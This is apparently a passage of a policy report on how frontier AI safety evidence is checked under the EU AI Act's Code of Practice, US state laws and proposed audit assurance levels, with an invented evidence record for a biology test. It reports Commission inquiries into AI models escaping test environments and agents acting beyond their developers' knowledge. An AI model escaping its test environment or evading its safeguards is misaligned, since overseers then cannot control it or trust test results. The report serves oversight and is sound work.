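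The developer must update the report if something materially undermines its reasoning, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or a discovery that past tests were invalid. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office sees the report with no redactions except those that national security law requires, but the public gets at most a summary.

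The Code covers some supplier failures better than others. Under it, developers should test how far their safeguards work as planned and whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated them. Those tests would cover the biological filters that never ran on Anthropic's vendor platforms. The Code's background checks are for contractors who might gain access to unreleased model weights or the systems that control access to them, so they might not have covered people who only chatted with Claude. The Model Report need only describe training data at a high level, though under the Code developers should also check the data for tampering.

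A signatory to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. Irregular is not a signatory, so the Code did not require it to warn anyone about its test environment.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100 staff in the AI safety unit.

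The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models. She called such testing an obligation of the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the detailed requirement is in the voluntary Code, so a company that hasn't signed it might dispute how much outside testing it must do.

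The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments. Reports differ on whether it first did so in October or on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

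The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

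A formal case would probably have to settle whether the Act covers models still being tested. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the rules would apply to a faulty test environment only after it had let a model escape, even if the same fault had already spoiled months of test results.

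Much of the regulator's information also comes from the companies. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including developers' test results.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, serving as the public summary of its safety framework under the European Code and as its framework under California law. It is weaker than the Code on outside testing. The Code's signatories commit to ensuring that outsiders test their models, subject to the Code's exceptions, while OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

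The two documents also differ on when a developer can skip the six-monthly update. The Code allows this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it is able to do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has) haven't changed. OpenAI would skip the update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". A new search tool might not count as a change in capabilities under OpenAI's wording, although it could defeat a claim based on filtered training text. OpenAI's public document is only a summary, and the company may have promised the AI Office more in the full version. Readers can't rely on the summary as a promise that outsiders will test any particular model.

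### The American rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In June 2026, the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its plan. Outsiders can read the plan, but they have to rely on the developer's own account of whether it follows the plan.

Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says a developer that grows large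 enough to qualify after that has 90 days to comply.

According to the technology reseller Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's attorney general. Carahsoft lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small for companies of this size, so the published report may do more to change their behaviour.

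Unlike an outside test, an Illinois audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the model is dangerous. The framework has to address third-party evaluations, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but a developer could address them by writing that it may use them. An auditor could then truthfully report full compliance even if the developer had commissioned none. A safety case can cite a clean Illinois audit as evidence that the developer followed its procedures. To support an inability claim, it would also need evidence that those procedures reveal dangerous abilities.

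The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so the Illinois audit is the stronger commitment, though it isn't required until 2028.

### Levels of assurance

A reader who sees the word "audited" needs to know how much the auditor was able to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

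They describe level 1 as the best practice in use at the start of 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, agreed that October, looks closer to level 2 than to level 1. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out company deception large enough to affect the conclusions.

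At level 1, the assessor in the novice example can report what the model did in its tests, but has to trust the developer's claim that this was the right model. At level 2, it might inspect training records and interview the people who prepared the checkpoint. At level 4, it could show that nobody had swapped the model for a weaker one.

Secrecy is an obvious objection, because to detect deception, an auditor needs to see much of what a company most wants to hide. Brundage and colleagues suggest either showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share. Relying on AI summaries would add a premise to the safety case, since the summarising model can miss things, as Anthropic's AI agents did when they searched its transcripts.

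Cost and capacity are harder problems. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to fund audits without the developer paying. They also want standard contracts that prevent companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and a body to oversee auditors. There are few qualified auditors, and the proposal would need many more without a drop in quality. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this work and could gain from wider demand for it. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, but most people who know what access an audit needs have carried one out.

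They also argue that audit findings should include the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Developers could adopt this immediately, at any level of assurance, because it requires better records but no new access.

### A record for one piece of evidence

The table below is a record for the assessor's report in the novice example, with invented details. "Code" marks a commitment under the European Code, which signatories can use to meet their duties under the AI Act. "Proposal" marks a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues, and "cases" marks a field inferred from the failures described earlier.

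| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim supported | With filters off and no search tool, the model gives a novice no meaningful help with a biological weapon. The report does not cover help to experts. | Code for the overall justification; cases for tying each result to one claim |
| Supplier | Four assessors, two with experience in virology laboratories. They wrote the tasks. A separate company ran the test computers. | Code for qualifications; cases for who ran the computers |
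| Model version and proof of identity | Checkpoint of 14 April, trained not to refuse. The developer recorded a hash of the weights, and server logs link the assessors' account to that file. Customers got a later version in June. | Code for the version; cases for the proof |
| Test conditions | 15 working days; chain of thought visible; 40 attempts at each task; no further training of the model. | Code |
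| Payment and conflicts | Fixed fee, regardless of result. The assessor has no other business with the developer, which could redact trade secrets but not block publication. | Code for independence; proposal for disclosing financial ties; cases for publication rights |
| Known defects | No success in 40 attempts still allows a success rate of up to about 7 per cent. Connection errors spoiled 12 runs, which the assessors excluded and did not repeat. | Cases |
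| Dependence on other evidence | The assessors chose topics from the same published list as the vendor's questions and the benchmark. | Cases |
| Expiry | Six months after the tests ended, or when the developer releases a new version, if sooner. | Code for six-monthly updates; proposal for automatic lapse |
| Events that force a fresh look | Further training; a search tool; a serious incident; a fault in the test computers; a leak of the tasks. | Code for changes, incidents and invalid tests; cases for leaks and faults at suppliers |
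| Replacement if withdrawn | A test by another assessor on different computers. Until then, the biology filter stays on for every user. | Cases |

The report looks weaker with the record than it does as a bare statement that an outside organisation found no meaningful help. Under the record's expiry rule, the report expired in June, when customers got a version the assessors had never seen. The developer then has to repeat the most informative tasks on the June model or show that nothing relevant changed after April.

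The assessors had 15 working days, five fewer than the 20 the Code gives as suitable for most tests. Their report still has some value, and the developer could explain why this test needed less time or pay for another week.

The entry on dependence affects the rest of the safety case. Because the assessors, the vendor's labellers and the benchmark share a list, the developer should not count their results as three independent findings. It could also ask the next assessor to choose topics without looking at the list. Neither the Code's list of contents for a Model Report nor the summaries of the Illinois law mention an entry on dependence.

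Records like this are most useful when they can be searched together. If the company that ran the test computers announces a fault, the developer can search for the company's name and find every affected report, claim and model the same day. Anthropic instead had to work out which of its runs could have reached the internet. A contract could also require the company to report faults to the developer, much as ISO/IEC 17025 requires an accredited laboratory to consider whether to notify its customers.

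The Code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their tests for ten years after a model goes on the market. Anthropic found its incidents by going back to the transcripts, and a description alone would not have been enough. The developer should keep the transcripts too, or have the assessor keep them if the developer isn't supposed to see the questions.
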